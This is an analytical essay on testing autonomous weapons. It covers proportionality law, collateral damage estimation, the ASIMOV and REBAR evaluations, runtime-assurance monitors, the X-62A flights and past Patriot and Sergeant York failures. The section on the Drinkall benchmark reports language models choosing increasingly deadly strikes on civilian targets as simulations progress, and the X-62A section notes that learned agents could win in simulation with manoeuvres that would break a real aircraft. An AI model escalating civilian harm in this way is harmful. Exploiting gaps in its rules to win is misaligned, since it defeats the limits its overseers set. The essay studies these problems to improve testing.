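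Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*. Three features of this rule make it hard to test.

An attacker has to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and the two have no common unit. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to value them the same way.

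The rule also concerns what the attacker expected before the attack, so the right answer depends on what the attacker knew, or should have known, when deciding.

Finally, the military advantage may depend on plans that only a commander knows. Suppose the drone finds a tank beside a bridge, with four civilians nearby. Destroying the tank matters much more if friendly troops will cross the bridge at dawn than if they won't. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. Two test cases with identical video of the tank can therefore have different right answers.

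### Why the casualty count is the wrong oracle

Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the civilian harm and military advantage expected when the decision is made, so a test oracle that counts civilian deaths in simulated attacks, and fails the drone if there are too many, can give the wrong verdict. Suppose a tank stands beside a road where a bus with 30 passengers passes during one attack in ten, and neither the drone nor its operator can see the bus coming. On average, nine out of ten identical decisions to attack would kill no civilians and one would kill 30. If all ten were made with the same information, they were either all lawful or all unlawful, but an oracle that counted deaths would pass nine and fail one.

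In February 1991 American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed hundreds of civilians. American officials said they had believed it was a command post and hadn't known that civilians slept there. Critics replied that the planners should have known, so the dispute is about information. If the officials' belief was reasonable, the deaths alone don't make the attack disproportionate. Conversely, an army that shells one parked truck in a packed market may break the proportionality rule even if the shell fails to explode and nobody is hurt.

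In the Galić case, the judges assessed proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed attacker could have expected excessive casualties. To apply that standard, testers need a record of what the drone and its operator knew at the moment of decision, and they should judge the decision before they learn the outcome. Outcomes from many attacks can still show whether an army's forecasts of harm are consistently too low.

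### What armed forces already calculate

Armed forces call these forecasts collateral damage estimates. The American method, set out in a 2012 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has five levels. Staff first check whether civilian buildings lie within the weapon's hazard area. If they do, the staff look at smaller weapons, different fuses or other ways to reduce the danger, and at the last level they estimate casualties. A simplified version of the calculation is:

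expected casualties ≈ floor area at risk × people per square metre × share of them likely to be hurt

If 400 square metres are at risk, with 0.05 people per square metre at night and a quarter of them likely to be hurt, the estimate is 5 people hurt. If the daytime density is only 0.01 people per square metre, the estimate falls to 1. According to the instruction, the method doesn't account for passing cars and pedestrians, which is a serious gap for a drone that finds and attacks tanks on roads.

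Commanders can compare the estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. Drinkall, drawing on work by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, reports a value of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for Afghanistan in 2008. Strikes above these values went to the defence secretary or, in some cases, the president for approval.

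Software can follow a cut-off exactly, and testers could check it with estimates of 29, 30 and 31, much as they check the arming rule. But the cut-off determines who approves a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Twenty-nine expected deaths would almost certainly be excessive for one supply truck, while 31 might not be excessive for a missile launcher about to fire on a city. A cut-off also gives staff a reason to produce estimates just below it, so an auditor should check whether estimates of 29 are unusually common.

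Some armies may set allowances for civilian deaths. Abraham's sources for the Lavender story said that, early in the Gaza war, the Israeli army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The army replied that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually. If the sources are right, the army used a man's rank to measure the advantage of killing him, regardless of what he was doing that day.

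### Testing the estimate

Blast effects are the easiest part to test. An army can detonate warheads near instrumented dummies and walls, then compare the actual damage with the predicted damage. Testers can interpolate between distances, as they do for other conventional weapons.

Predicting how many civilians are present is much harder. According to Abraham, software used in Gaza started with a building's usual number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house that usually had ten.

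Suppose 100 such houses each held a family of ten, and half the families left. The software would estimate five people per house. Its total of 500 would be correct, but 50 houses would be empty and the other 50 would still hold ten people each. With a cut-off of seven, it would clear all 100 for attack. If the army then struck only when it believed a militant was at home with his family, nearly every strike would hit a house with ten people in it.

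A test team should therefore compare predicted and actual numbers in the situations that lead to attacks, not across a whole district. Observers on the ground could count everyone within 30 metres of a tank at the moment the drone would have fired. The team should report underestimates separately from overestimates.

Checking estimates after real attacks is harder. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. An army that relied on its own records would have concluded that its predictions were far more accurate than they were.

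Even a perfect estimate of civilian harm does not determine whether an attack is lawful. If the drone correctly predicts that four civilians will die, the attack may be lawful when the tank is shelling a crowded village and unlawful when its crew has abandoned it.

### Who can make the judgement?

Ronald Arkin, who argued that machines might respect the laws of war better than soldiers, also designed software to make them do so. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component that sits between a robot's planner and its weapons:

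1. It checks a proposed attack against stored prohibitions, such as a ban on firing into a cemetery, and blocks the attack if it breaks one.
2. It checks that the robot's orders call for an attack on this kind of target.
3. It compares weapons and firing positions, looking for a combination that would destroy the target with little civilian harm. If every combination would cause more harm than the target's military importance justifies, it blocks the attack.

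The case for encoding the judgement is that a program applies the same limits every time and leaves a record, whereas soldiers already make these trade-offs under fire and often inconsistently. The Naval Postgraduate School has a related project to express mission orders in formal logic, so that software can check them for ambiguity and contradictions. Its long-term aim is to show that no technological limitation prevents people from holding robots to the kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans.

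Testers could verify either system against its stored rules, but somebody has to supply those rules. In Arkin's design, people decide how important each target is and how much harm that importance justifies. An order could allow 500 civilian deaths for one tank and still contain no contradictions.

In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher thought machines could estimate civilian harm, because armed forces already do much of this by a set procedure. They doubted that machines could soon judge military advantage, which changes as a battle develops. They proposed that people set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each type of target in advance, and that the machine compare its estimate with that limit.

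Testers can check whether the drone estimates civilian deaths accurately, compares the estimate correctly with the commander's limit, and breaks off the attack when people arrive. The commander remains responsible for the limit, which can go out of date. A limit of two deaths per tank might be defensible while the tanks are overrunning a town, but not three hours later when they are retreating. Restricting where and how long the drone operates reduces this risk.

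The roboticist Noel Sharkey rejected delegation altogether. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he separated an "easy" proportionality problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do least harm, from a "hard" one, deciding whether to attack at all. He argued that machines might help with the easy problem, but that the hard one has no objective measure and needs a person who can weigh the circumstances and answer for the decision. Others add that letting a machine decide to kill violates the victim's dignity, however accurate the machine is. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called on governments to strengthen safeguards after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's refusal to allow its products in fully autonomous weapons.

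Schmitt and Thurnher's approach is the most useful of these for a test team, because it separates the facts a machine must get right from the value judgement a person must defend. But Sharkey's objection becomes stronger the longer a drone operates on a limit set in advance, since the person who set the limit knows less and less about the attack it permits.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. Its *ASIMOV* programme aims to score both the "ethical difficulty" of a situation and a system's readiness to handle it, with adherence to the commander's intent as a central concern. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use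 of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* reports that the programme has two phases and is planned to last 24 months.

The framework in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the closest thing to a published result from ASIMOV. The paper doesn't name ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, and several of the researchers are at Kitware, one of the program's seven contractors. The researchers broke five Pentagon principles for AI down into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. They then ran a simple search drone through 215 simulated set-ups with different approaches, concealment and civilian positions.

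The drone was good at classifying vehicles and people and usually accomplished its mission, but it often failed a requirement not to mark targets near civilian bystanders, even in set-ups with low difficulty scores. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. A test of target recognition alone would not have revealed this problem.

The scores are easy to misread. In one example table, the "ethical difficulty" of detecting vehicles depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, which all affect visibility. A failure can also raise the difficulty score. In a worked example, a drone passes three checks and scores 30 with 100% confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67%. A contractor could make the drone look better after this failure by quoting only the score and leaving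 out the confidence.

People supplied the right answers. The researchers chose the checks and the pass marks, and users can adjust the difficulty tables. The requirement to keep away from bystanders is also a precaution, much like the fictional drone's 30-metre rule. It doesn't involve weighing bystanders' lives against the value of the target.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) did try to combine the two in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They work at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, and had Pentagon support, though their paper doesn't name the programme either. They scored two invented scenarios on "force protection", a stand-in for military advantage, and on "proportionality". A higher proportionality score makes an attack easier to permit. They then calculated each scenario's total with three sets of weights.

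| Source of the weights | Force protection / proportionality | Scenario 1 (scores 15 and 4) | Scenario 2 (scores 8 and 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the simulation | 0.54 / 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison with other attributes | 0.50 / 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Comparison with an expert's expectations | 0.07 / 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The weapon looks better suited to scenario 1 with the first two sets of weights and to scenario 2 with the third. The ranking changes when the weight on force protection falls below about 0.46, and no experiment can show whether the weight should be above or below that value.

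Weighting attributes by how much they vary is also alarming when casualties are high in every scenario. Akay and colleagues explain that casualties then vary little and should get less weight, because they don't help to distinguish the options. That may be sensible for ranking options, but under article 51 an army can't discount civilian deaths just because all its plans would cause many of them. The researchers also assume that acceptable measures of the ethical attributes already exist, but finding them is most of the problem.

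### The "Red Lines and Grey Zones" benchmark

Drinkall's 2025 benchmark, which counted language models' strikes on civilian targets, also measured how much civilian harm the models would tolerate. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and began with one country's surprise attack on another. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

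Drinkall gave every civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths. This was the average civilian death toll of the three deadliest matching events in a database of recent conflicts. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

| Model | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Average deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
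|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

The averages exclude strikes on military targets. All three models chose more harmful strikes later in the simulations, which a single-question test would have missed. The differences in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant. Drinkall also cautions that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression.

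These figures don't measure proportionality, because the benchmark assigns no value to the advantage of a strike. Military targets have no casualty figure, so bombing a command bunker under a block of flats would add nothing to a model's score. The fixed death counts also come from past attacks, chosen because they had the worst outcomes. The three railway attacks killed 61, 18 and 12 people, and their average isn't what a commander would expect from a strike on an empty station at night.

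Averaging expected deaths per strike can make a model look better when it attacks more targets. If a model strikes only a railway station, with 30 expected deaths, its average is 30. If it also strikes nine bridges, which add 45 expected deaths, the total rises to 75 but the average falls to 7.5. A buyer comparing models should ask for the total as well as the average.

Drinkall supplied the target categories and casualty values but no standard of acceptable harm. He suggests that future work compare models with human decision-makers. *WARBENCH* (2026), a newer benchmark with 136 scenarios, includes tests of whether language models stay within legal limits on tactically sound actions, but it would also need such a standard to test proportionality.

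A panel could provide part of that standard. Suppose 20 experienced commanders and military lawyers each judge 100 scenarios, knowing the expected harm and advantage but not the outcome. If at least 18 of them agree on each of 60 scenarios, the test team could require the drone to match the panel on those 60. The team would have no oracle for the other 40, and the drone should refer such cases to a person or hold fire.

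## Limiting a system's use where its behaviour cannot be specified

Even when testers can't specify how a drone should judge a case, they can check that it holds fire. Engineers apply the same idea more widely by setting exact limits on a learned function and testing those limits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which covers systems that act physically in the world, recommends several ways to do this.

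### Operating domains

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which an army may use a system. The method in the guidebook closest to this is task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for a few tasks and add more as evidence accumulates, much as people in training earn qualifications one at a time. The table shows a possible domain for the fictional drone.

| Limit | Example | Can the drone check it? |
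|---|---|---|
| Area | A box of 10 by 10 kilometres | Yes, while it has a reliable position signal |
| Hours | Daylight only | Yes, with a clock |
| Duration | At most 40 minutes after launch | Yes, with a timer |
| Weather | No rain, and visibility of at least 5 kilometres | Partly, because haze is hard to measure from the air |
| Target type | Tanks without improvised armour | No, someone has to check recent intelligence |
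| Surroundings | No harvest under way and no refugees on the roads | No, someone has to find out before launch |

The drone can't check the target type because it would first have to recognise the tank under the armour, which is the task it may fail at. A person can check the last two limits, but their information goes out of date, since refugees may reach the road 20 minutes after launch. The time limit therefore also restricts how old that information can become.

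Limiting where a system may be used lets the same number of tests cover a larger share of the permitted conditions. Suppose the army allows its use at only four of the ten distances in the test plan, in three of the six kinds of weather, against two of the five backgrounds and at six of the twelve times of day. The 115,200 combinations fall to 4,608, and 1,200 passes could cover about a quarter of them instead of 1%. The army can't drop any of the four kinds of camouflage, because the enemy chooses those. An enemy who learns the limits can also move tanks in conditions where the system may not be used, such as rain.

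The drone also needs a rule for when it cannot determine whether it is still inside the domain. Suppose a jammer blocks its position signal when it is 500 metres inside the boundary. The drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the error grows by up to 20 metres a minute. If it flies parallel to the boundary, the error could reach 500 metres after 25 minutes, so the drone might have crossed the boundary by then. A cautious requirement would treat "unknown" as "outside" and make the drone hold fire from then on. Testers can check this by jamming the signal on a range.

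The problem is worse if the drone has left the domain and nothing indicates it. An enemy may transmit a false position signal, or haze may thicken too gradually to trigger a weather sensor. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might pick up some of these changes, but it makes mistakes too. An army that expects false signals therefore needs a second way to check position, such as matching the ground below against a map.

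### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance puts a separately verified monitor around a learned function and lets it override that function. The Department of Defense calls it a deterministic "wrapper". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. On the drone, it would work like this:

1. The learned controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action, such as a steeper dive.
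2. A verified monitor uses the drone's height and speed to work out whether the drone could still recover after that action.
3. If it could, a switch passes the action to the flight controls.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to a simple, verified backup controller, which levels the drone out and climbs.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. If v is the speed of descent and a is the rate at which the drone can slow its descent, then

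switching height = lowest permitted height + v × delay + v²/(2a)

Suppose the drone must stay above 100 metres. It is descending at 40 metres per second, takes half a second to respond, and can slow its descent by 20 metres per second every second. It would descend 20 metres before responding and another 40 while slowing to a stop, so the monitor must switch at 160 metres. If the monitor waited until 100 metres, the drone would descend to 40 metres.

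Testers can check the monitor, the switch and the backup controller without understanding the learned controller's weights. They also don't have to repeat those checks after every retraining, although the learned controller still needs regression testing. The guidebook also recommends isolating safety-critical code from other code, so that changes to the other code need less testing. This would reduce testing of the drone's map display but not of its recogniser, because the recogniser's mistakes can kill people wherever its code runs.

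The safety guarantee holds only if the figures in the formula are accurate. If the drone carries extra weight and can slow its descent by only 15 metres per second every second, it will sink to about 87 metres. Real aircraft also have to avoid other aircraft and stay within limits on speed and turning, and escaping one danger can lead to another. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a boundary that combines these constraints and check it in real time.

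### Why recognition is harder to monitor

A monitor can enforce the rule "do not hit the ground" because the drone can measure its height and calculate how much room it has left. The equivalent rule for a recogniser would be "never label a bus as a tank". To enforce that, the monitor would have to tell which objects were buses. If it could do so reliably, the army could use the monitor as the recogniser and remove the learned model. A second learned model could serve as an imperfect monitor, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

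A monitor can still limit what a drone does after it misidentifies a target. It could block attacks outside the permitted area, after 40 minutes, or on anything shorter than five metres. Suppose the drone mistakes seven civilian vehicles for tanks. Two are outside the area, and another is a car shorter than five metres. The monitor would block those three attacks but allow the other four, on buses and lorries that satisfy every rule.

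*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused mainly on dangers to the vehicle itself, such as collisions. It extends runtime assurance to high-level commands, checking whether a car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor could reject an order that would leave the drone without enough battery to return, but it could not determine whether the target was a tank.

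The method also requires a safe fallback. An anti-tank drone can usually hold fire safely, though it will miss some tanks, but if a ship's gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the ship may be lost.

### The X-62A flights

The best-known flight tests of learned combat agents used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Kohler reported for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights.

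The agents had learned to fight in "billions" of simulations, according to a programme manager, and consistently beat human pilots in them. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could have won with a turn that would have broken a real F-16. The team added the rule before the live flights.

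The X-62A also had a safety system dating from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The team left this system unchanged when it installed the learned agents. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this design let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours.

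In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. The Pentagon said the team had also developed ways to train and test the agents on staying within flight limits, avoiding collisions, following combat training rules, respecting weapons engagement zones and keeping a clear line of fire.

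The flights are weak evidence about how reliable the agents are. Even if pilots had never needed to take over in the 21 flights, the calculation for error-free tests would show only that they would need to in at most about 13% of similar flights. The software also kept changing, so the flights weren't repeated trials of one system. They didn't test recognition in realistic conditions either. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

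### A pilot tries to break the limits

A later experiment tested the limits more directly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that gradually mixes a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands instead of switching suddenly:

executed command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. If a pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a forbidden area, the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, and λ is 0.9, then the pilot's command contributes 4 degrees per second towards the area and the backup's contributes 9 away from it. The aircraft therefore rolls away at 5 degrees per second.

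In September 2024, a human pilot in the X-62A deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force during five flights. The altitude limits in one test were 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The system kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits, but g-forces briefly exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model used in the design. The researchers still counted all 14 test points as successes, which is reasonable for a limit with some margin. However, a mathematical guarantee about a simplified model doesn't fully cover the real aircraft.

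A learned agent might press against the limits in ways a human pilot wouldn't. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system with a neural network flying the aircraft, but only in simulation. The system prevented violations after the researchers tuned it. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the project trained the agents in simplified, randomised simulations to see whether their skills would transfer to live flights in the X-62A.

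### What newer combat drones had shown by 2026

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters. The first two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made rapid progress in 2026:

- In July, the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an air-to-air missile for the first time, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*.
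- In October, an F-22 pilot controlled one of Anduril's drones from the cockpit, according to Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.
- In November, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range.
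- By the end of November, a YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, adds that earlier flights had checked whether the drone carried out operators' commands precisely, and that the Air Force had ordered both types into production.

These tests show that the aircraft can follow commands, coordinate their flight and release weapons. They show much less about target recognition. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A fired at a digital target, so the shot didn't test whether its sensors could distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner.

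On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A runtime monitor that relied on the same wrong figures could also misjudge when to intervene, so it needs an independent source for these values. The company updated the software and resumed flights in May. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich defending the Air Force's choice to accept risk in testing "instead of operational risk". That choice is reasonable, because losing an uncrewed aircraft in the desert is better than discovering the fault in combat.

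### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case combines evidence about a weapon, including flight tests, data records and operating limits, into a structured argument that a claim is true. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the Pentagon's AI office, limits its main claim to when the system is "operating within its defined scope", so the argument depends on the operating domain.

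The main claim about the fictional drone could be that it attacks at most 1% of the civilian vehicles it passes inside its operating domain, and holds fire outside that domain. The team breaks this into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and looks for "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model names at most 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks | 7 mistakes in 1,000 passes | The true rate could plausibly be 1.3% |
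| The test vehicles resemble local traffic | A survey of 400 vehicles in July | The army will use the drone during the October harvest |
| The drone holds fire outside its domain | 299 boundary crossings without an attack | The team jammed the position signal but never falsified it |
| Crews use the version that the team tested | A check of the model file and the drone's chip | Developers released an update last week |

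The first row is useful because the drone passed its original test with the same result. That result is clearly not enough to support the claim when the two are compared, so the team has to collect more evidence or weaken the claim.

The main claim also depends on all four smaller claims being true. If reviewers give each one a 95% chance, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. Reviewers should also check what the table leaves out, such as a person standing beside the tank.

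### Can the argument hide weak evidence?

Critics object that a long, orderly argument can make poor evidence look convincing, especially when the people who wrote it want approval. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases can become intricate, and that it is hard to assess how much overall confidence they justify because some of the judgements are subjective.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, a type of assurance case, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work on the safety case.

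The guidebook recommends recording the defeaters, responding to each one, and revising the case as the system develops. Kapusta and colleagues add that separate reviews can also hide problems. A cybersecurity team may check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and neither may notice that a doctored image can make the robot move dangerously. An argument shared between the two groups makes such a gap easier to find.

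I would expect this to work only if people outside the project look for the defeaters and have the authority to delay approval.

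## Which lessons of older weapons software failures still hold

The Nimrod's safety case failed without any machine learning, and hand-written software has caused well-documented failures in other weapons. Official reports on these failures help to distinguish problems that are new with learned functions from those that armies already knew about and didn't always act on.

### When a failure pattern counts as new

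A failure pattern counts as new here only if a test team could have followed the classical procedure perfectly and still passed a system that fails this way. That procedure consists of written requirements, traceability, developmental and operational testing, and regression tests after a change.

"Perfectly" means that the team makes no mistakes, has enough time and is under no pressure to approve the weapon. It can't mean testing every possible input, because then no fault would escape and nothing would count as new. The team may still do what the procedure allows, such as testing a sample of conditions, interpolating between them and using the traceability record to decide what to retest.

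Suppose a programmer mistyped a number, so the fictional drone's warhead arms at 250 metres instead of 300, and the team never tested a distance below 300. This is an older kind of failure, because the procedure calls for a test at 299 metres, which would have caught the mistake.

### A clock error at Dhahran in 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

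When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and searched only a small area around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the computer's clock, which counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer used only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every tenth it counted. The search area moved away from the missile accordingly:

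shift = target speed × accumulated clock error

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud was outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Engineers designed the Patriot to move often, run for only a few hours in one place, and shoot down aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. After four hours, the search area for such an aircraft would have shifted by only about 9 metres, so a team that tested the software against its original purpose could reasonably have passed it. In the Gulf, the Army used the Patriot from fixed positions, for days at a time, against missiles more than twice as fast. The classical procedure calls for new operational tests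 when the use changes that much, and a test as long as the actual use would have exposed the fault.

The Army came close to preventing the deaths. On 11 February it received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. The shift grew steadily with time and the Patriot lost its target at 50%, so it could track targets for only 20 hours (8 × 50/20). GAO found that officials had not calculated this limit because they presumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected version reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

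Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in at most 90 seconds. Crews could have followed an instruction to restart every eight hours, but they couldn't tell from "very long" when to restart. American commanders had also decided not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so the Army had to learn about the fault from Israeli recordings.

### Patriot's criteria for missiles in 2003

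Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by written criteria, including their flight path and the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found the criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. It counted them as one of several contributory factors in the loss of the aircraft.

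Testers who compared the computer's answer with the criteria would have found no fault, because the Tornado matched the criteria and the error was in the criteria themselves. But the classical procedure also includes validation, and a team that flew friendly aircraft along their usual routes home, some with their identification equipment switched off, would probably have found the error.

The criteria were too broad, like the hypothetical recogniser that labels everything longer than six metres a tank. Tighter criteria might have missed an Iraqi missile that nobody knew about, but officers could at least have read both versions and weighed that risk against the risk to their own aircraft. A learned classifier has no written criteria to tighten. Its developers can retrain it or limit its output with a fixed rule, but they can't look up how wide a range of objects it will classify as missiles.

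### Sergeant York

Target recognition in weapons failed long before developers trained it on examples. The Sergeant York was a US Army anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, with radar to find aircraft and a computer to aim it. The defence secretary cancelled it in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of the 614 guns it planned to buy.

GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports that the gun met or exceeded 141 of 163 contract specifications (87%) in testing. Two of the shortfalls were in correctly identifying certain incoming objects, though the details were classified. Connor (1984), a GAO official, had already told a Senate committee that the contractor's tests had not shown that the gun could classify targets with its search radar. Stars and Stripes (1985) later reported, citing officials familiar with the results, that the software had never been able to distinguish low-flying targets,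 especially hovering helicopters, from trees, rocks and hills.

The most famous stories about the gun are anecdotes. *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die*, a very hostile 1984 article in Washington Monthly, says that one gun locked on to a latrine fan during a test, and credits the story to a reporter at Defense Week. It also says that in July 1984 the Army fitted a target helicopter with one radar amplifier and, when the gun still couldn't detect it, added more until there were four. The Army explained that Soviet helicopters were larger than the target, but an unnamed Pentagon radar expert told the magazine that the amplification was many times what the size difference required. GAO is more restrained, though it did call the July test inconclusive because it had limited realism and too few trials.

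The classical procedure rejected the Sergeant York, as a perfect version of it would have, but only in the fourth year of production. The Army had postponed most of the realistic testing to save time, and fixed prices for each year's order gave officials a reason to keep buying.

The contractor's warranty required the company to correct any failure to meet the specifications in controlled tests, but it didn't cover performance in operational tests. A drone buyer could easily accept a similar warranty, under which the contractor would have to correct a false identification rate above 1% on a test range but not a rate of 5% among refugees' cars.

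### Lessons that hold unchanged

All three cases support testing a weapon as soldiers will use it. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* describes the same failure to do so across defence software, where testers relied on inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together. The Sergeant York's designers used proven parts to reduce risk, but had serious trouble making them work together.

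Tests should also run the system for as long as its users do. The drone flies for at most 40 minutes, but if crews leave its computer running in a truck for three days between flights, the team should test it after three days of continuous running.

Independent judges matter because people can reach opposite verdicts from the same tests. In 1985 the Army compared the Sergeant York with the older Vulcan gun in 51 valid mock battles of 30 minutes each. The Sergeant York was supposed to cut friendly losses to air attack by 27% to 36%.

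| Evaluator | Basis of the judgement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Mainly the gun's 1,200 or more chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | The trials, without some in which it judged the aircraft harmless | Met the mission criteria |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| Pentagon's operational test office | The Army's test data | Ineffective, and only a marginal improvement |

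The Pentagon objected to part of this account, saying that the experimentation centre's report was never meant to be final and that the Army's last assessment had better data. Even so, the Army's official verdict was much more favourable than that of the one evaluator outside the Army, and the defence secretary accepted the outside evaluator's verdict.

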